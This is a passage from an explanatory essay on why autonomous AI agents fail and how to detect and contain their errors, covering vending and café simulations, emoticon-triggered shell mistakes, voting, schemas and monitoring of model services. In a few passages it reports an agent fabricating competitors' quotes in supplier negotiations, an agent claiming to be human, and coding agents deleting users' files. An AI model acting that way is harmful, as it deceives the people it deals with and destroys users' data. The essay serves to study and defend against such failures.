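These models are now old, and Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since made it harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in a year, though it calculated this figure rather than having a person take the test. According to Epoch AI, even the best models make only a small fraction of that.

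A bank balance doesn't show how an agent earned the money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers, and that it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds in a version of the test where agents compete. Claude Opus 4.8's lower score doesn't necessarily mean it made more mistakes, because it turned down at least one chance to fix prices (*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes its reasoning).

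Other simulations give similar results. In *MerchantBench*, eight models ran online shops for a simulated year, and the best set-up ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. Some agents gradually stopped acting. Others saved a wrong assumption in their notes and relied on it more each time they reread it, much like the program that relied on an outdated sales file. In *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation of a vending machine network, four of five agents did worse than a simple program that controls stock by fixed rules.

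### Project Vend and a café in Stockholm

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put an agent called Claudius, a version of Claude, in charge of a shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a vending business. In the second phase, newer models, better tools and a fixed procedure for checking prices and delivery times largely eliminated money-losing weeks.

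Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent running on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. When Claudius asked for lenient treatment of a customer, the manager approved about eight requests for every one it refused. Anthropic writes that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which makes sense for two copies of one model. This is an example of correlated failure, though Anthropic did not test a manager built on a different model for comparison.

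Employees sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". These exchanges resemble the loops that single models fall into, except that each agent's output served as the other's input. Stricter instructions eventually stopped them. Nobody had provoked the exchanges, whereas some of Claudius's other mistakes happened because employees were trying to trick it, so those mistakes show less about ordinary use.

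In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent based on Google's Gemini a budget of $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm with human baristas. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent, Mona, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. A member of Andon Labs suggested that earlier orders had dropped out of the model's context window, so the model could no longer take them into account. Each order was valid in itself, so there was no error for the software to report. In November the café was still unprofitable. On many days the cost of Mona's tokens matched or exceeded the takings, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. Cafés can fail for many reasons unrelated to software, so the unneeded orders are better evidence of a model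 failure than the losses are.

### Emoticons in coding requests

An agent can also start by misreading the request. *False Friends in the Shell* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to create a folder called tmp, and later to delete the folder, adding a friendly "~". In the command language of many computers, that character stands for the user's home directory. The agent reads it that way and deletes all the user's files.

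To test how often this happens, the researchers searched a public collection of about 62,000 emoticons for those that resemble code. They added these to the ends of requests in four programming languages to make 3,757 test cases, then ran each case five times on each of six models from 2025. On average, 38.6% of the answers did something other than what the user wanted. The rate ranged from 34.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 43.8% for GLM-4.6.

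More than 90% of the wrong answers were silent failures, meaning commands that would run without an error. Another model classified 52% of these as harmful beyond failing at the task, for example because they would delete files the user wanted to keep. This implies that about 18% of all answers were harmful silent failures.

The percentages don't estimate everyday risk, because the test favoured the emoticons most likely to cause confusion. It also counted any answer that worked differently from the expected one, which may include ordinary coding mistakes. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 60 developers and found that 14 had used emoticons when coding with a model, only two of them daily. The share of errors that were silent is more informative, because a command made of valid symbols will usually run, whatever it means.

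Adding a warning about emoticons to the prompt made little difference. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate fell from 39.2% to 38.6%, and GLM-4.6's rose. Running the model inside an agent didn't solve the problem either. Of 105 requests that had confused GPT-4.1 mini, 76% still caused errors in one widely used agent framework and 68% in another. The two most robust models did better largely because they asked the user what the symbol meant, which doesn't help in an unattended workflow, where no user is there to answer.

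### Whether a task's difficulty predicts failure

People who supervise an agent can't read everything, so they tend to check the work that looks hard, which makes sense only if the errors are in that work.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, compared models' errors on questions such as additions and anagrams with how difficult people judged the questions to be. The models did better on questions that people found easy. But for the larger, more refined models, there was no range of easy questions where they made no errors or where people reliably spotted the errors. These models also avoided fewer questions than older ones and gave more answers that were wrong but sounded sensible. The models studied are now several generations old, so the paper's error rates no longer apply.

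Later tests suggest that the pattern has partly survived. GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels, from simple lookups to jobs that combine many tools. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' consistency usually rose or fell steadily with difficulty, depending on the model. They had expected it to be lowest on the middle level, where success should be most uncertain. Sensitivity to rewording and tool faults was not systematically linked to difficulty. The agents' confidence was a slightly poorer guide to success on harder tasks. However, GAIA's designers set these levels, and a supervisor who sees only the request might judge the difficulty differently.

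The mismatch is clearer in individual cases. Mona arranged electricity and internet for the café, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, but on some days it forgot to order bread. In τ-bench, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. The Phi-4 reasoning models got stuck in loops more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

Difficulty still helps predict where most failures occur, but it becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose that 100 of the company's 500 daily runs look hard and fail 10% of the time, while the other 400 look easy and fail 1% of the time. Checking only the hard-looking ones exposes 10 of the 14 failures. If a better model lowers the rates to 1% and 0.5%, there are only three failures a day, but two of them are in the runs that nobody checks. The same shift happens whenever a model improves faster on hard-looking tasks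 than on easy-looking ones.

### How serious the risk is

There is a strong case for letting agents work alone. The best ones now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. On a set of 21 programming tasks with three attempts each, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026). Three of its five failures were on one task, and it solved each of the other 20 at least once. Agents can also retry after an error message, and Anthropic's second shop did much better than its first within a few months.

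People also mistype customer numbers, forget orders and approve refunds they shouldn't. An agent that spoils 2% of its runs may still do better than the office workers it replaces. Few of these studies can show whether it does, because they rarely test people on the same work. *Vending-Bench* had only one human participant. The people in *MerchantBench* did far better than the agents, but running a simulated shop is not much like data entry.

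The main argument against letting models work unattended is about the kind of errors they make, more than the number. An office has procedures for the mistakes people usually make, and a manager knows which employee is careless with figures. But a model can write a correct program and then save its output under a name with a Chinese character in it, which no manager would think to look for. Copies of an agent also share the same weaknesses, unlike a group of clerks, and can repeat an error hundreds of times before anyone arrives in the morning.

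Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. They note that coding assistants became popular despite their faults because a programmer reviews the work. Their argument seems right for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers. It is less convincing for work that a program can check completely, since failures are detected and the agent can simply try again. Most office work falls in between. For example, a program can confirm that an invoice has a valid customer number, but not that the number belongs to the right customer.

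## Detecting and containing the failures

The choice of safeguard depends on whether a failure shows in the output and whether it goes away on a second attempt:

| | Visible | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Format and character checks, repetition counters and token caps, followed by a retry | Votes among independent answers; calculation by code; comparison with other records |
| Systematic | The same checks, followed by a different model, a reworded prompt or a person | Calculation by code; comparison with other records; test prompts with known answers; a person who looks at the original |

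A server fault can belong in either row, because with sticky routing like Anthropic's, a retry usually reaches the same faulty server.

### Checks on the form of an answer

The simplest safeguard is a *validator*, a program that checks the output against a *schema*, which lists the fields an answer must have and the type of value in each. The validator rejects gibberish, answers that break off halfway, and answers with text where a price should be.

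Developers can also add rules that the values must satisfy. European account numbers (IBANs), for example, contain two check digits that depend on the other characters, so a program can detect any single wrong digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits. If customer numbers had check digits too, a program would detect 4417 written in place of 4471.

A character check rejects text in the wrong script. If a file path may contain only unaccented Latin letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, the check would catch the 极 that DeepSeek's V3.1 put into users' paths. Customer names can be in any script, so the program can require that a name appear exactly as it does in the source document. Neither rule catches an allowed character in the wrong place, such as a "~" meant to sound friendly that a coding agent reads as the user's home directory.

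A repetition counter stops an answer when the same words recur too often. A low threshold would reject many price lists, while a high one lets a loop run for hundreds of tokens. Agents also need a counter for repeated actions, such as the same command producing the same result three times in a row, because each step of a loop can look normal by itself. Counters miss reasoning that repeats the same ideas in new words. The early-warning classifiers described above can detect some of it, but they also flag many sound answers.

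### Caps on tokens and spending

A token cap ends every loop, including those that a counter misses. Asking for brevity in the prompt can't replace it. When Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked Qwen3-8B to limit its thinking to 256 tokens on school arithmetic problems, it used 433 on average. With a limit of 1,024, it used 735. The model seemed to think for about as long as the problem required, regardless of the limit in the prompt.

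A cap can also cause failures if it is too low. Verma ran the same model on 1,319 arithmetic problems and changed only the cap:

| Cap in tokens | Answers cut off | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 2.3% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

Verma recommends running sample tasks and raising the cap on answer length until almost no answers reach it. The software should also record why each answer ended, because an answer cut off at the cap may look complete.

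A cap on total tokens does the same for a whole job. If an invoice normally takes 5,000 tokens, a limit of 20,000 per invoice means that 500 invoices can use at most 10 million. An agent that buys things also needs limits on quantities and prices. A quantity limit could have stopped Mona's order of 3,000 rubber gloves for a small café, though many small unnecessary orders would still get through.

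### Why valid JSON can still be wrong

Many services can use *constrained decoding* to guarantee output in JSON, a common format for structured data. Before each step, the software removes every token that would break the schema. If the next value has to be a number, for example, only digits and a few signs remain. This doesn't make the value more likely to be correct.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constrained decoding, four of the models produced valid output on 79% to 93% of the tasks, and the fifth did so on all of them. With constrained decoding, all five produced valid output on every task.

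In a task about a receipt, two models read the prices correctly but wrote them as text. Constraining their output to a schema made them write numbers, which solved the whole problem. Another task required a web search and an email. The smallest model called only the search tool, and the constraint didn't fix this because the schema accepted a single call. A model with a billion parameters made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

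Verma found a similar gap on a standard test of tool calls. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B wrote valid JSON every time even without the constraint, but only about 55% of their calls had the right function and arguments, and the constraint didn't change that. For Qwen3-8B, the constraint raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. When no tool suited the request, Mistral called one anyway in 54% of cases. Stronger models choose better, but a schema can't ensure that they choose correctly.

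Constraints can also lower accuracy. In other tests by Verma, they lowered it by 1.2 to 25.3 percentage points, depending on the model. They can also hide a failure. Suppose a schema requires an order number and a scanned invoice has none. An unconstrained model might write "not found", which a validator would reject. If the software allows only digits, the model has to write a number that looks like any other order number. A schema should therefore allow an empty value wherever the information may be missing.

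### Retries and votes

A retry works when a check has detected the failure and the cause is random. If 1% of attempts have a format error, three independent attempts will all fail only once in a million. If the cause is systematic, every attempt fails. The retry should start in a fresh conversation, without the failed answer. Retrying an action is riskier. If a payment went through but the confirmation got lost, a second attempt pays again unless the bank recognises the payment's reference number.

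Silent errors don't trigger a retry, so developers often request several answers and take the most common one, a method known as *self-consistency*. If three independent answers are each wrong with probability e, the probability that at least two of them are wrong is

3e²(1 − e) + e³

For e = 0.05, the vote is wrong 0.7% of the time, so it removes most of the errors. For e = 0.95, it is wrong 99.3% of the time, so voting raises an error rate that was already high.

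A model's average error rate doesn't show which case applies. Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong. Voting cuts the errors to 0.7% if every question carries the same 5% risk, but removes none of them if the model always fails on the same 5% of questions.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how much voting can achieve when errors are random. The task was the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system gave GPT-4.1 mini the strategy, the previous move and the current position. It discarded answers that had the wrong format or exceeded 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning. It then requested more answers until one move was k votes ahead of every other. If the right move has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

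p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the wrong move wins about once in 970,000 votes, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle would be 34%. With k = 4, it would be 98.9%. If p is below 0.5, a larger k makes the right move less likely to win.

The system completed the puzzle without error. In a separate test, two runs over the same 10,000 positions had no errors in common, so the mistakes were not strongly systematic. But the puzzle suits voting unusually well, because the prompt contained the strategy and each step had one correct answer. A short program could also have solved it without a language model.

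### Why wrong answers often agree

Wrong answers do less harm if they differ from one another. If three answers all differ, there is no majority, and the program can pass the question to a person. Voting can work even when most answers are wrong, if the right ones agree and the wrong ones are scattered. Voting among 40 answers raised the accuracy of PaLM, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on school arithmetic problems, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

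Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers agree. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so Althoubi could compare the two modes in the same model. Each model answered every problem eight times. If n of the answers are wrong and n_a of those give the answer a, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

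sum over a of n_a (n_a − 1) / (n (n − 1))

If four of six wrong answers match and the other two are unique, the chance that two wrong answers picked at random match is 12/30, or 40%. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 30% without reasoning to 49% with it.

Reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of problems that models got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting among eight answers corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors, whether or not the models reasoned.

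Strong agreement among a model's repeated answers to a question is weak evidence that the answer is right. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is rough, because the data came from students' own runs and nobody recorded the exact model versions.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a simple formula for the value of correlated votes. If the errors in any two of N attempts have a correlation of ρ, the attempts are worth only

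N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. The paper tried to lower the correlation by giving each attempt a different strategy for solving the problem, but this didn't help.

### A second model

Different models can share many of the same weaknesses. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

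Comparing several runs of a model is more useful for flagging uncertain answers than for choosing one. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), the majority answer of three Gemini runs scored 77.4% on questions about videos, slightly below the 78.5% from a single call, because the runs tended to misread the same scenes. The paper's system instead sends questions on which the runs disagree to another model. It misses questions on which all the runs make the same mistake.

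A second model can also review work instead of repeating it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug from March 2026 that made Claude Code discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code and the related repositories to two of its models, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't, so a reviewer's ability matters as well as its independence.

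### Calculation by code and approval by people

Ordinary code can take over any step that follows fixed rules, such as adding up prices or checking whether an order number exists. Code doesn't share the model's weaknesses, so it works against systematic errors too. But it still gives a wrong result if the model gives it the wrong input. A faulty copy of Gemma 3 added 15 + 15 + 15 and got $100, when the right total was $29. A calculator would have corrected the sum to $45, but the model had chosen the wrong numbers to add.

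Comparing two sources is a stronger test than calculating from one. If a program adds up the lines of an invoice and compares the sum with the printed total, it will catch a single misread amount. Two errors can still cancel out, and the test doesn't show whether the supplier delivered the goods.

Human approval is most valuable just before steps that nobody can undo. Holding these steps until morning gives a person time to check them, and the delay does little harm if the work isn't urgent. The person should see the original document next to the model's result, because a wrong customer number looks fine by itself.

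People miss faults too. The Claude Code bug got past several human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and employees' own use of the product. Someone who has to approve 500 payments, of which only one is wrong, is likely to stop looking carefully because almost all of them are correct. Approval therefore works better if earlier checks select a few doubtful cases for a person to review.

### Noticing that a service has changed

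Each of these checks covers one answer or one job. A change in the service can make many jobs worse at once, and the provider may take weeks to announce it, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2025.

Running *fixed test prompts* with known answers every day, through the same service and settings as the real work, can help detect failures sooner. Past jobs make good test prompts, especially those that once went wrong. But a small set detects only large changes. In spring 2026, Anthropic's own tests at first failed to reproduce the problems Claude Code users were reporting. An instruction to keep answers short had passed weeks of testing before a broader set of tests revealed a 3% drop in one evaluation.

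A *pinned version* is a model name with a date or number that is meant to keep referring to the same model. It protects against a surprise upgrade, but customers can't see whether the provider has changed the software that runs the model or the way the model is compressed. Pinning also doesn't cover the product built around the model, which is where the Claude Code faults arose.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes by sending services the letter "x" every hour and recording the log probabilities for the first token of the answer. About 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter provided these probabilities. At GPT-4.1 prices, this method would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for asking 100 algebra questions every hour.

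The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each is one company's copy of one model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so most of the changes remain unconfirmed.

### Comparing answer distributions

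Even when a service returns only text, the frequency of each answer reveals something about the model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly 53. Ten such tasks, each in four languages, gave 40 answer distributions per model.

Bruckner compared two distributions P and Q by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

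JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

Here H(P) = −sum of p_i log2(p_i) is the entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The prompts have to stay exactly the same between tests. In the study's data, DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus chose heads in 16 of 30 coin flips in English but in 26 of 28 in Chinese (*DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus Behavioral Fingerprint*).

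With all 40 distributions, the method could reject 92.7% of false claims about which model was answering while accepting 92.7% of true ones. With eight distributions, or about 120 one-token questions, the error rate rose from 7.3% to 10.6%. This is good evidence that answer distributions can reveal when a provider has substituted an entirely different model.

The study gives weaker support for using them to detect gradual changes. Most of the false claims involved unrelated models, which are easier to tell apart than two versions of the same model. Bruckner didn't test how the distributions shift over several months, and left out services that always reason before answering. The error rate is also too high for an automatic alarm, because a daily check that wrongly rejected an unchanged model 7.3% of the time would raise about two false alarms a month.

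Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, designed a test for changes to a model over time. They look for short prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied at temperature 0, so that tiny rounding differences decide the answer. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and then only one of the two answers appears. If the model hasn't changed and both answers are equally likely, three responses to the same prompt will all match a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, this will happen on all five only about once in a thousand tests.

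The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which said the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly tests would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year. The study covered only cheap endpoints, and the method fails if a service hides its reasoning, so it may not work on many of the leading hosted models.

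Neither method shows whether a change made the answers worse. An alarm is a reason to run the more expensive test prompts before the next job.

### A worked design: paying invoices overnight

Suppose that a company receives 500 invoices a day. A model reads them at night, and the company pays them the next day. The design below lets the model read documents but never send money:

| Layer | What it catches | What still gets through |
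|---|---|---|
| Before the run, 30 old invoices with known answers | A broken template, a badly degraded model | Faults that affect few invoices or begin later that night |
| A schema with optional fields, a token cap and a character check | Gibberish, loops, cut-off answers, stray scripts | Plausible wrong values |
| Up to two retries in a fresh conversation | Random visible faults | Systematic faults, which go to a person |
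| Code that adds up the lines and compares the supplier, account and order number with the company's records | Misread amounts, wrong accounts, duplicate invoices | Errors in fields with no second source, such as the type of expense |
| A second reading by a model from another developer | Errors that only one of the models makes | Errors that both models make |
| A limit per payment, and a stop if more than 5% of invoices fail a check | Very large errors, a server fault that affects many invoices | Small errors spread over many nights |
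| Human approval in the morning | Doubtful cases that the earlier layers flagged | Errors in invoices that nobody flagged |

In a made-up example, the model gets 10 of the 500 invoices wrong, 4 visibly and 6 silently. Retries fix three of the visible failures, and the fourth goes to a person. Checking against the company's records catches four of the silent errors, and the second model catches one. If the second model's answers also wrongly flag 10 correct invoices, the person has 16 invoices to examine instead of 500. One wrong invoice goes undetected, perhaps because both models booked a repair as office supplies.

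If a server fault spoiled half of the invoices one night, the test invoices or the 5% limit would stop the run. The company would then pay its suppliers a day late, which is usually cheaper than correcting 250 bookings.

The remaining errors are hard to count because nothing flags them. An employee could compare ten randomly chosen paid invoices a week with the originals, but if one invoice in 500 has an error, this would find only about one a year. Suppliers' monthly statements are a better check on amounts because they cover every payment, but they don't show errors in categorization, such as a repair booked as office supplies.
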